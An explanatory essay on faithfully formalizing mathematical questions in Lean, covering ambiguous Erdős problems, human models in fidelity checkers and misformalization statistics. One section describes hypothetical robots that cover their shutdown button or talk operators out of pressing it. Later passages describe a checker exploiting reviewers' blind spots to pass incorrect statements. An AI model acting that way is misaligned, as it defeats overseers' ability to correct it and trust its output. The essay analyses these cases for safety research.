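*Formal Conjectures* includes a question, Erdős problem 978, that changed because people tried to formalize it. The problem concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor into simpler polynomials. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n. A number is m-power-free if it is not a multiple of the m-th power of any whole number above 1, so 12 is cube-free but not square-free.

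According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to formalize this question showed that it needed more hypotheses. The revised version requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p, some value f(n) is not a multiple of p^(k−2).

The condition on primes rules out polynomials such as this one:

f(n) = n⁵ − 5n³ + 4n + 8

The polynomial f(n) = n⁵ − 5n³ + 4n + 8 has degree 5, so the question is whether f(n) is cube-free infinitely often. The first three terms equal (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2). Among five consecutive whole numbers, at least two are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so the product is always a multiple of 8. Adding 8 gives another multiple of 8, which is 2³, so f(n) is never cube-free. The answer to the original question is therefore "no", but Erdős would surely have found it uninteresting. The conditions in his earlier paper on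 the subject, *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdős, 1953), would not have excluded this polynomial, because its leading coefficient is positive and its coefficients have no common factor, as the paper assumed.

A Lean version on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* page gets the condition wrong, with p^(k−1) where the revised wording has p^(k−2). The polynomial above meets this weaker condition, because f(0) = 8 is not divisible by the fourth power of any prime. The answer built into the Lean version is therefore false, since it implies that this polynomial has infinitely many cube-free values when it has none. The exponent k − 1 may have come from a companion question on the same page, about (k − 1)-power-free values, where it is correct.

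This slip is an ordinary translation error, but the exclusion of powers of two is harder to classify. The exclusion makes sense in the companion question because the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 2³, so some polynomials of degree 4 have no cube-free values. But once the condition on primes is explicit, that condition already removes these trivial cases. The exclusion also means that the revised general question no longer covers the problem's own example, whether n⁴ + 2 is square-free infinitely often, because that polynomial has degree 4. The Lean page therefore has to include that question separately.

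A version without the exclusion would be simpler and closer to the original, so it would better meet two of Carnap's criteria. Erdős's wish to avoid trivial cases is no reason to prefer either version, since both avoid them.

### Three readings of "density"

The different versions of problem 978 resemble each other, but in problem 741 different meanings of one word have led to different answers. Problem 741 concerns a set A of whole numbers and the set A + A of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can A always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

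The density of a set measures what share of the numbers from 1 to N it contains as N grows. This share may not approach a limit. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11 percent of the numbers up to 9,999 but 56 percent of those up to 19,999, and the share keeps swinging between about these two levels as N grows. The set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but it has no natural density, because that exists only if the share approaches a limit.

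| Reading | What "positive density" means | Is the split always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The share approaches a positive limit | No |
| Upper | The share keeps returning above some fixed positive level | Yes |
| Lower | The share eventually stays above some fixed positive level | Open |

These readings enclose the informal notion much as D and V enclose validity. A set with positive natural density has positive density on every reading, and a set whose upper density is zero has positive density on none. But no theorem can prove the readings equivalent, because the set of numbers that begin with 1 has positive upper density but no natural density. An answer on one reading also doesn't carry over to the others, because a stricter meaning of "density" requires more of the two parts but also assumes more about A + A.

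Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an AI system called AlphaProof Nexus on the problem. The system disproved the Lean statement, which used natural density. Bloom then remarked that Erdős probably meant upper density. The researchers changed the statement, and the system proved that the answer is yes.

The proof shows why the meaning matters. It cuts the whole numbers into blocks, each far longer than everything before it, and assigns A's members to A₁ and A₂ in alternate blocks. At the end of one of its own blocks, A₁ contains nearly all of A's members so far, so A₁ + A₁ contains a substantial share of the whole numbers up to that point. A₁ gains no members in the next block. If A₁'s block ends at 1,000 and A₂'s ends at 1,000,000, then A₁ + A₁ has no members between 2,000 and 1,000,000, and its share falls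 to at most 0.2 percent. The share recovers in A₁'s next block, which is enough for positive upper density. But if the blocks grow fast enough, the low points approach zero, so this split does not answer the question for lower density. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the lower-density version remains open, although Bloom's site marks the problem as solved.

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the disproof helped diagnose what Erdős had meant. A disproof by itself is weak evidence of that, because Erdős asked whether the split is always possible, and "no" is a legitimate answer. His other writing doesn't favour upper density either. Erdős and Niven defined "asymptotic density" as the lower limit of the share in an early paper, *The α+β Hypothesis and Related Problems*, and called this a natural definition. The same AI system again exposed an ambiguity in problem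 125, which also asks about the density of a set of sums, and its revised wording says "lower density."

The same difficulty arises outside these two problems. In the introduction to Host (2019), *A short proof of a conjecture of Erdős proved by Moreira, Richter and Robertson*, the journal's editors note that another of Erdős's questions about sums is precise only once someone decides what "dense" means. Erdős may have had upper density in mind for problem 741, or he may have been asking loosely, content to see what was true.

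The second part of Problem 741 is about bounded gaps instead of density. It asks whether there is a set A for which every whole number is a sum of at most two members, but which cannot be split into A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have bounded gaps. According to *Short proofs in combinatorics and number theory* (2026), Erdős believed he had such a set but could not complete the proof. That paper constructs one, and so did AlphaProof Nexus. "Bounded gaps" has one standard meaning, so nobody disputed whether they had answered the same question.

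Sometimes researchers can ask the person who posed the question what it meant. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two classes of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version for real-valued functions. Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions, so his question had an exact meaning that the formal statement had missed. The researchers then found a counterexample for the complex-valued version.

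When a problem has no settled meaning, mathematicians can choose one reading or state several. Bloom had to choose a single version of each problem for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems for testing AI systems. Where a problem allowed several questions, he picked the one he thought best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to write several formal statements of an ambiguous problem, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* page includes all three readings of "density". This second approach is better when a project can include several statements, because it keeps questions, such as the lower-density one, that a single version could leave out.

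### An agent that does not resist shutdown

Keeping every reading is harder when a definition has to control what a machine does. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied how to design an AI agent that lets its programmers correct it. Their simplest case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should not resist shutdown, but "not resist" can be defined precisely in more than one way.

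Let p(a) be the probability that someone presses the button if the agent takes action a, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. Let U be the agent's utility, a number that measures how well things turn out by its own standards. Here are two possible conditions:

- Not preventing: the agent takes an action a only if p(a) ≥ p(a₀).
- Indifference: for every action a, the agent expects the same utility if someone presses the button as it does if nobody presses it.

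Suppose an indifferent agent expects utility v(a) from action a whether or not a press occurs. If p(a) is the probability of a press, the agent's overall expected utility is p(a)v(a) + (1 − p(a))v(a) = v(a). This does not depend on p(a), so the agent has no reason to make a press less likely, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so by accident.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to stack some crates. Stacking them against the nearest wall is worth 10 to the robot, and stacking them elsewhere is worth 9. The shutdown button is on the nearest wall, and the crates would cover it. If the robot did nothing, there would be a 20 percent chance of someone pressing the button. An indifferent robot covers the button because 10 is more than 9, and the chance of a press falls to zero. This robot satisfies indifference but violates the condition of not preventing.

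Conversely, a robot that values its work at 10 and being off at 0 is not indifferent, but if it is bolted to the floor and cannot affect the button, it never lowers the chance of a press. Neither condition implies the other, so they cannot enclose "does not resist" the way D and V enclose validity.

In ordinary English, the robot with the crates probably isn't resisting, since resistance suggests a purpose. But Soares and his co-authors wanted programmers to be able to correct a faulty agent, and a covered button prevents that. They noted that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working. Here their purpose is a good reason to require more than indifference, and choosing the stronger requirement partly involves working out what they wanted.

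Their purpose helps less in another case. An operator misreads a gauge and reaches for the button. The robot reports the correct reading, and the operator decides not to press. The robot has lowered the chance of a press, so it has violated the condition of not preventing one. Forbidding such reports would cause needless shutdowns, but allowing them would let a faulty robot talk people out of stopping it, perhaps by choosing the true facts most likely to change their minds. A more careful formula could permit some reports and forbid others, but somebody would first have to decide how much influence a robot should have over the people who can switch it off, which the phrase "does not resist shutdown" leaves open.

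The people who wrote a phrase can say what they meant by it, but that does not entitle them to choose between the conditions for everyone who later builds or works beside such a robot. That choice belongs to the people responsible for the robot and those it could harm. The robot could usefully point out the cases of the crates and the gauge, but it has the weakest claim to choose, because it would be setting the limits of people's control over it.

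## The argument that fidelity cannot be checked without modelling intent

If a question has several possible meanings and the asker had none of them in mind, somebody has to choose one. More often the asker did mean something exact, and a checker only has to find out what it was. The argument that a science-only AI cannot do even this has four premises:

1. A formal statement is faithful if it matches what the asker meant.
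2. The text of a question and the mathematics behind it do not determine what the asker meant.
3. To find out what the asker meant, a checker has to represent the asker's beliefs and aims.
4. A representation of someone's beliefs and aims is a human model.

If all four premises are true, anything that can check fidelity contains a human model. The argument is valid, but it applies only to questions for which every premise holds. Two of its expressions are also ambiguous. "What the asker meant" can refer to the public meaning of the asker's words or to a private intention, and a "human model" can be anything from knowledge of notation to a prediction of what a reviewer will approve.

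### Public meaning and private intention

Researchers who automate formalization often define a successful translation as one that captures intent. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, translate programming tasks into logical formulas that a program's outputs must satisfy. They assume that every task has a set of correct input–output pairs, which are the ones the user intends even if the text is ambiguous. A formula is correct if it allows exactly those pairs. They conclude that no program can check this directly, because only the user knows the set. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) also requires a translation to capture the intent behind a statement.

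Yet checking the main example that Dai and colleagues use requires no knowledge of the user. The task is to return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting positions from zero, the answer is 1. The formula that an AI model wrote most often also allowed −1 for this list, which anyone who reads the task can see is wrong.

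*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) instead compares a formal statement with the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the sentence, whatever the sentence's author had in mind.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to prefer a standard of this kind in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, a common deciduous tree. But his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers can tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear, buy and sell gold, but only a few need to know how to test for it. When everyone else says "gold", they refer to the metal that passes the experts' test.

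Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had identical thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam argued that the Earth man's word still referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If so, even a perfect model of a speaker's mind would not reveal what the speaker's words refer to.

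The meaning of mathematical vocabulary also depends on experts. Suppose a physicist asks whether the Fourier series of a continuous periodic function, its expansion in sines and cosines, always converges to the function. The physicist pictures a continuous function as a drawable curve, smooth except for a few corners, and for such curves the answer is yes. But the mathematical definition of "continuous" also includes some very jagged functions whose series fail to converge at certain points, so the answer is no under the public meaning of the question.

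A physicist who hears of these functions might accept that the answer is no, or object that the question was never about them. Public meaning is the right standard only for someone who accepts the correction, because that person was relying on the experts' definition all along.

Public meaning also fails as a standard when the asker makes a slip. Every word in Erdős's 1995 statement of problem 75 has a standard meaning, but the question they form is not the one he intended. Competent mathematicians would accept a formal version of that statement as expressing what it says, so the formal version would be faithful by the definition in *The Faithfulness Gap*. Someone who wanted to answer the question Erdős meant to ask would need a standard based on his intent.

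### What the text and the mathematics leave open

A sentence by itself often has more than one reading. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a way to record which parts of a Lean statement match which parts of its source. Each record includes the definitions, notation and standing assumptions that the sentence relies on, along with any conventions the source leaves unstated. Even with this context, some parts have reasonable readings that lead to opposite verdicts, and these parts get a third label besides "faithful" and "unfaithful".

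According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a formula expresses a sentence only in combination with a background theory and a list of what its symbols mean in ordinary language. For example, "for every x, if P(x) then Q(x)" could mean that every square is a rectangle or that every whale is a mammal.

In both cases, though, more text can supply much of what is missing. A textbook, for example, usually defines its terms a few pages before using them. The premise that text does not determine meaning is therefore plausible for a single sentence, but much less plausible for a sentence read with the rest of its book.

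W. V. O. Quine gave a much more radical argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses it means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing to other things and asking "Gavagai?" But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the speaker's answers fit all three translations.

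The linguist could ask whether two sightings were of the same gavagai. But this requires a translation of "the same", and the linguist could translate it as "stages of the same animal" and keep the odd reading of "gavagai". Quine concluded that several complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and yet conflict with one another.

If even a lifetime of behaviour does not settle what a sentence means, a few lines of text cannot. But Quine's thesis undermines the rest of the argument. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, Quine claimed that there is no fact about which translation is correct, not that meanings are hard to discover. There would then be no correct meaning for a model of the asker's mind to identify, and a human checker would be no better off than a machine.

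Mathematics has a harmless version of Quine's problem. Set theorists can define each natural number as the set of all smaller ones, so that 3 is {0, 1, 2}, or as the set that contains only the number before it, so that 3 is {2}. The sentence "1 is a member of 3" is true under the first definition and false under the second. The difference doesn't matter in number theory, because every statement of arithmetic has the same truth value under both definitions. *The Faithfulness Gap* allows for differences like this by accepting statements that are provably equivalent.

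In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Nick Bostrom argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. Ordinary ambiguity is a bigger risk when checking formal statements. In problem 741, for example, the answer depends on which meaning of "density" is chosen.

A checker does not always have to determine exactly what someone meant. *Safe Autoformalization* observes that a formula used to reject faulty products need not be equivalent to the intent. It can be stricter, as long as it accepts only things that the intent allows. A similar idea works for theorems. The proof that a fluid can break down without an outside force answers both versions of the Navier–Stokes question, since zero counts as a smooth force, so a checker could accept it without knowing which version was meant. No single theorem can do this for problem 741, because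 two of its readings have opposite answers.

### Rules in place of a model of the asker

On Grice's account, understanding a speaker means recognizing an intention. The usual reasoning about Erdős problem 728 looks like a good example, because it attributes both beliefs and aims to Erdős. It assumes that Erdős, as an expert, would have noticed that a = b = n solves the problem as written, and that he wanted to learn something from the answer. It concludes that he must have meant something else.

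A checker could reach the same suspicion by following a rule such as "if a supposedly open question has a two-line answer, distrust the statement." People would have learned this rule from seeing how others ask questions, but a program that follows it need not represent anyone's beliefs, just as a spell-checker can flag "teh" without modelling what the writer was thinking.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as trivial. A two-line answer is suspicious for a listed open problem but normal for an exercise. An AI that solves famous open problems in days cannot use its own effort as the measure, because many questions that people find hard would look too easy to be genuine. It could instead use the length of the shortest proof it finds, with a different threshold for each kind of source, but those thresholds would still contain a little information about what people find easy.

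Repairing a question is also harder than rejecting it. The rule shows that the text of problem 728 is defective, but not which upper bound is missing. A preference for simple repairs, or for repairs that resemble the rest of the sentence, would suggest a bound with a logarithm. That would be a reasonable guess, but someone would still want to confirm it from what Erdős wrote elsewhere. The flaw in problem 75 was not apparent, so the rule would not detect it.

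Rules can replace a model of the asker when a mistake can be detected from the mathematics alone. Otherwise, a checker needs evidence about what this particular person wanted, which may come directly from the asker. A program can show the asker two formal versions and a case where they differ, then record which version the asker chooses, even if it could not have predicted the choice.

### Degrees of human model

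Whether a system that stores such facts has a "human model" depends on how broadly one defines the term. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of a system that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. A checker of formal statements could represent much less than that.

| What the system represents | Example | Safety worries |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | In number theory, "log" with no base is the natural logarithm | Almost none |
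| Field convention | A question about sets of numbers up to N usually concerns large N | Slight |
| One author's habits | An early paper co-written by Erdős defines density as a lower limit | Slight if the author is dead, more if the author reviews the results |
| Reviewers' approval | Reviewers tend to overlook the case n = 0 | Serious |

A model of humans becomes more worrying as it captures more of what people will accept, rather than what they mean. A system can use information about a convention to write a correct statement. But information about which mistakes reviewers overlook makes an audit less independent, because the system can use it to write an incorrect statement that passes review.

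A model of one author falls between these cases. Erdős is dead, so nobody can manipulate him and he will not audit any formal statements. But Ben Green has told researchers whether their formal version matched his question, so a detailed model of what Green would accept is also a model of a reviewer. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about models with morally important experiences could apply to a full simulation of Erdős's mind, but not to a note about his definition of density.

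A capable system could cross these boundaries. Suppose a system knows that mathematicians often start the natural numbers at 1 and that Lean starts them at 0. It could work out that a mathematician reading Lean code is likely to miss errors at zero, even if nobody told it anything about reviewers. A system can therefore infer reviewers' weaknesses from a field's conventions, at least if it has some reason to look for them.

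Kumar and Garrabrant would probably distrust permitting only the upper rows of the table. They concluded that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. That advice suits a system that designs cities, but a few facts about notation and convention help a checker of formal statements a lot, and they carry little risk as long as the system gains nothing by passing a bad statement.

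### Reading a question without learning about people

A fidelity checker has to compare a formal statement in Lean with a question in ordinary language, so it must be able to read both. A system that can read ordinary language almost certainly learned from things that people wrote. Current AI systems learn language from enormous collections of text, which include advertising, courtroom arguments and complaints as well as mathematics.

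Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Such a system might become very good at proving theorems, but it could not read Green's list of problems.

Developers might avoid the dilemma by writing the translation program by hand instead of training a model. Hales has argued for controlled natural languages in mathematics, which are restricted forms of English that a program can translate by fixed rules. Such a program would contain only the notation and conventions its programmers put in. But somebody would first have to rewrite each question in the restricted English. A careless rewrite of Erdős's problem 741 would still choose one meaning of "density", and the program would carry that choice into Lean.

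Another possibility is to train a system only on mathematical papers. It would learn conventions and the habits of individual authors, but much less about how people respond to flattery or threats. It would still learn something about people, because papers are full of phrases such as "it is easy to see", and the system could learn from them where authors expect readers not to check.

Developers could also use two systems, one that reads questions and one that only proves theorems. This would keep models of humans out of the prover, but the system that reads the questions would check fidelity, so the checker would not be science-only.

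The dilemma establishes that a system comparing prose with Lean must contain some information from people, but not that this must include information about what reviewers approve. The hand-written translation program has no information about approval, and the reader trained on papers would have only a little.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In a conversation published in 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the case for avoiding human models. Garrabrant's main reason had changed since 2019 and now concerned what inspectors can detect inside an AI system. With enough work, inspectors might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling a system that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. A rule against any thinking about people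 would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation.

Shah agreed that the second rule is harder to enforce but was more optimistic about oversight in general. Shah also preferred to rate human modelling from 0 to 10, and started from the view that a system's rating depends mainly on its task. On that view, a physics system could learn from human feedback and still do little human modelling.

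Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. Feedback on a system's results alone may contain little information about the people who give it, but if they also judge how the system reasons, it will learn much more about them. Shah accepted this and, with an admittedly made-up figure, guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but would add only about 1 percent for a marketing system.

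Theorem proving is low on Shah's scale for both its task and its feedback. A proof checker judges the results without human involvement. Fidelity checking is higher on both. The task refers to what a person meant, and no program can settle whether a statement is faithful, so the training signal must come from people's judgments. A system that learns to agree with those judgments will also learn the judges' mistakes. Trainers can reduce this effect by taking statements that experts have carefully vetted and deliberately breaking them, for instance by deleting a condition, so that they know the altered statements are wrong without asking anyone.

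Garrabrant's simple rule also doesn't work for fidelity checking. An inspector can stop a prover that is found to be thinking about people, but if a fidelity checker is thinking about what Erdős wanted, the inspector has to decide whether that is part of its job.

Shah had earlier objected that useful AI systems need a lot of information about what people want, and that any system with that much information can model people. The objection is strong for an AI that plans a city but weaker here, because checking a single formal statement takes very little of that information. To choose among the three readings of "density", a checker needs answers to at most two yes-or-no questions, and a living asker can provide them.

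Garrabrant conceded that a system without human models would have to discover how to reason by itself, and that people might not be able to follow its reasoning. Shah thought avoiding human models was safer for systems somewhat more capable than people, but more frightening for far more capable ones. A very capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people, and could do so quickly. Shah considered the approach based on human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was not sure which approach was riskier, and argued that researchers should study both because the risks differ in kind.

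### A number that may not exist

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that faithful translation into Lean is "harder than any computational problem." If they are right, no AI can do it reliably, with or without a model of human intent, and the debate over whether it needs one seems unnecessary.

Some of their evidence concerns proofs rather than statements. In one estimate, OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean proof uses five. Such differences do not affect whether the final theorem is the right one. Their theorem about the limits of translation starts from a different example.

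A textbook author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k. The author then defines two numbers:

- m is the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k.
- r = 1/(m + 1).

Finally, the author remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which looks too obvious to need a proof.

If p is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 but none for n = 1, since 1 is odd. So m = 1 and r = 1/2, and the author's remark is true. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. Then m does not exist, so r has no value and the remark does not refer to anything.

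Lean does not report a problem in that case. The natural translation of "the smallest natural number such that" uses `sInf`, which returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets m = 0 and r = 1, and accepts the remark, since 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation. They hold that no faithful translation exists when m does not exist, and that a trustworthy translator should decline to give one.

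Such a translator would have to determine whether m exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide this for every polynomial when k is 9 or more. The proof has three steps.

1. For every computer program there is a polynomial with nine unknowns for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program eventually halts on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions.
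2. For that polynomial, m exists exactly when there is an input on which the program runs forever.
3. No program can decide, for every program, whether there is such an input.

The question is harder than Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a program halts on a given input. An oracle that could answer every halting question would let the translator check whether the equation has a solution for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on. This search would eventually find m if it exists. Otherwise the search would never end, and no finite number of the oracle's answers would prove that m does not exist.

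Logicians classify this level of difficulty by the form of the question, which here is "there is an n such that, for all x₁, …, x_k, the polynomial is not zero". Questions of the form "there is … such that for all …", followed by a condition that a computer can check, are called Σ⁰₂. This one is Σ⁰₂-complete, meaning that a method for solving it would solve every other question of that form. Bastounis and colleagues also produce examples at every higher level by adding further alternations of "for all" and "there is" to the definition of m. This is precisely what they mean when they say that translation is harder than any computational problem.

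None of this difficulty concerns intent. The author's definition is clear, and so is the author's belief that m exists, but even a complete record of the author's thoughts would not show whether that belief was true. The result therefore does not support the claim that a checker must model the asker.

The argument also depends on the view that a faithful translator must refuse when m does not exist. A translator can avoid that decision in at least two ways. It can write "if m exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which Lean can prove for every polynomial. Or it can write "m exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which is well-formed even when it is false. Bertrand Russell proposed the second treatment in 1905 for sentences such as "the present King of France is bald". The author's intent does play a small part in choosing between the two. The author called the remark obvious, and the algebra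 is obvious while the existence of m may not be, so the conditional version is probably closer.

Even among translators that accept the duty to refuse, the theorem rules out only those that always give a correct answer. A translator that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid every mistake, and Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI will have to admit ignorance in many cases. The theorem also does not show how often hard cases occur in ordinary mathematics. The halting problem has no general solution either, but programmers regularly prove that particular programs halt.

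Bastounis and colleagues state the result as a limit on AI, but its proof applies to any method a computer could carry out, including one a person follows with pencil and paper. A human translator would escape the limit only with a power of insight no computer could reproduce, and nobody has shown that people have one. When mathematicians are unsure whether a number exists, they usually write "if it exists" and carry on, and a science-only AI could do the same.

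## How often misformalizations depend on intent, and how well AI judges find them

A checker can find many misformalizations by comparing the Lean code with the prose it came from. It needs to know more about the field or the asker only when the prose is incomplete or wrong. The results of two studies led by Google DeepMind seem to conflict on how often that happens. In the *Formal Conjectures* collection, most of the errors that people fixed were plain mistranslations. But when researchers gave the AI system Aletheia 700 Erdős problems, about four in five of its technically correct solutions did not answer the question Erdős had intended.

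### The errors people fixed

*Formal Conjectures* counts 291 misformalizations that contributors have found and fixed:

| Level | Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

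Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 errors, or 87 percent. In these cases the source was accurate and explicit, so anyone who knew Lean well and read the source carefully could have found the mistake. Another 23 errors came from conventions not stated in the source. Only 16, or 5.5 percent, came from sources whose wording did not match what the author meant.

The true share of source faults is probably higher. These are only the errors that people noticed, and a faulty source that looks sound, as in Erdős problem 75, is harder to notice than a mistranslation.

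A smaller collection suggests the same. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes Lean statements of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. After people had written and reviewed the statements, several audits with AI models found formalization mistakes for 11 papers. The audits also found 7 other papers whose published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. So 7 of the 18 problems, or 39 percent, began in the source text. In *Formal Conjectures*, unstated conventions and source faults together make up 13 percent.

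Counting fixed errors does not reveal how many remain. *Formal Conjectures* therefore also reports an audit of 100 statements from an early release. Half were solved research problems, and the rest were textbook results, supporting lemmas and tests of definitions. The audit found 14 unfaithful statements:

- 7 had small changes of meaning that left a valid problem, at least as hard as the intended one.
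- 4 were impossible to prove as stated.
- 3 were weaker than intended, and at most 2 of these had a trivial proof.

The three weak statements matter most for a benchmark, because a system could get credit for proving too little. A mathematician who wanted an answer to the original question would also care about the seven altered statements, since solving a different problem may not answer that question. The figure of 14 is a lower bound, and the sample contained no open problems.

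### The questions Aletheia answered

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's own checking component, which works in ordinary language, narrowed its answers to 212 candidates. Mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
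- 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős intended.
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

Five of the 13 appeared to be new, and the other eight had solutions in the existing literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proving theorems, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

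Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79 percent) missed the intended question. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the misreadings to Aletheia lacking definitions given on Bloom's site. Others came from copying mistakes or omissions, either on the site or in Erdős's own papers. The number of answers counted as meaningful fell during the study as the team and outside experts looked more closely at the literature and at what the problems meant.

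The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Aletheia answered questions in prose and so could not make the Lean translation errors that dominate *Formal Conjectures*. Excluding those, the collection has 39 errors, 23 from unstated conventions and 16 from faulty sources. Feng and colleagues also found more problems with conventions than with sources.

Aletheia probably misread problems more often because it did not have the site's definitions. Avoiding many of these misreadings required only a page of definitions that Bloom had already written, not insight into what Erdős intended.

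The percentages are also shares of different things. The 87 percent is a share of known errors and the 79 percent is a share of correct solutions, so neither measures how often problems are misread or misstated overall. The 50 misread problems are 7 percent of the original 700, which is a minimum because Aletheia may also have misread problems that it failed to solve.

### Why solved problems are often flawed ones

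A mistake in a statement often makes it much easier to prove or disprove, so flawed statements are probably more common among solved problems than in the collection as a whole.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of 1,000 statements are flawed. An AI system solves half of the flawed statements but only 1 percent of the sound ones:

| | All statements | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
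| Flawed | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Sound | 950 | 9.5 | 940.5 |
| Share flawed | 5% | 72% | 2.6% |

About 72 percent of the solved statements are flawed, even though only 5 percent of the whole collection is. The system is 50 times as likely to solve a flawed statement as a sound one, so the odds that a solved statement is flawed are 50 × 5/95, or about 2.6 to 1.

This effect shrinks as AI systems get better at solving sound problems. If the system in the example solved 20 percent of the sound statements instead of 1 percent, it would solve 190 of them, and only 12 percent of its solutions would be to flawed statements. A high share of solutions to flawed statements can therefore mean that the sound problems were too hard for the system, rather than that the collection had unusually many flawed statements.

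Results in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) follow this pattern. An AI model translated competition problems into Lean, a small prover tried to prove the resulting statements, and automatic checks looked for unfaithful statements among those it proved. On MATH-500, a set of relatively easy problems, the prover proved 46 percent of the statements, and the checks flagged about 10 percent of those as unfaithful. On the 2025 AIME, a much harder American school competition, it proved 9 percent, and the checks flagged 87.5 percent of those.

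Most of that rise came from the prover solving fewer sound statements. Solved statements that the checks did not flag fell from 41.6 percent of all statements on MATH-500 to 1.2 percent on the 2025 AIME, while solved statements that the checks did flag rose only from 4.4 to 8.1 percent. The AIME has just 30 questions a year, so its figures are unstable. The flagged share of solved statements was 75 percent for the 2024 competition and 50 percent for 2026.

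However, a set of solved problems can contain few or no misformalizations. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, also assumes that misformalized conjectures are likely to be easier to resolve. But it reports that human reviewers found no misformalizations among 44 conjectures from the encyclopedia that an earlier AI system had resolved. One possible reason is that the encyclopedia lists the first terms of each sequence, so a formalizer can test a Lean definition against known values. If almost no statements are misformalized to begin with, few are likely to appear among the solved ones, even if they are easier to solve.

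### How often AI judges agree with people

If fidelity checking requires knowledge of people, language models have plenty of it from training on human writing. Several 2026 studies compare the models' judgments with those of human experts.

*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. It also introduces MA-Align, a test for judges made up of 200 AI-written Lean translations, labelled by humans and selected for a better balance of matches and mismatches. Every translation compiles, so a judge has to decide only whether it matches its source.

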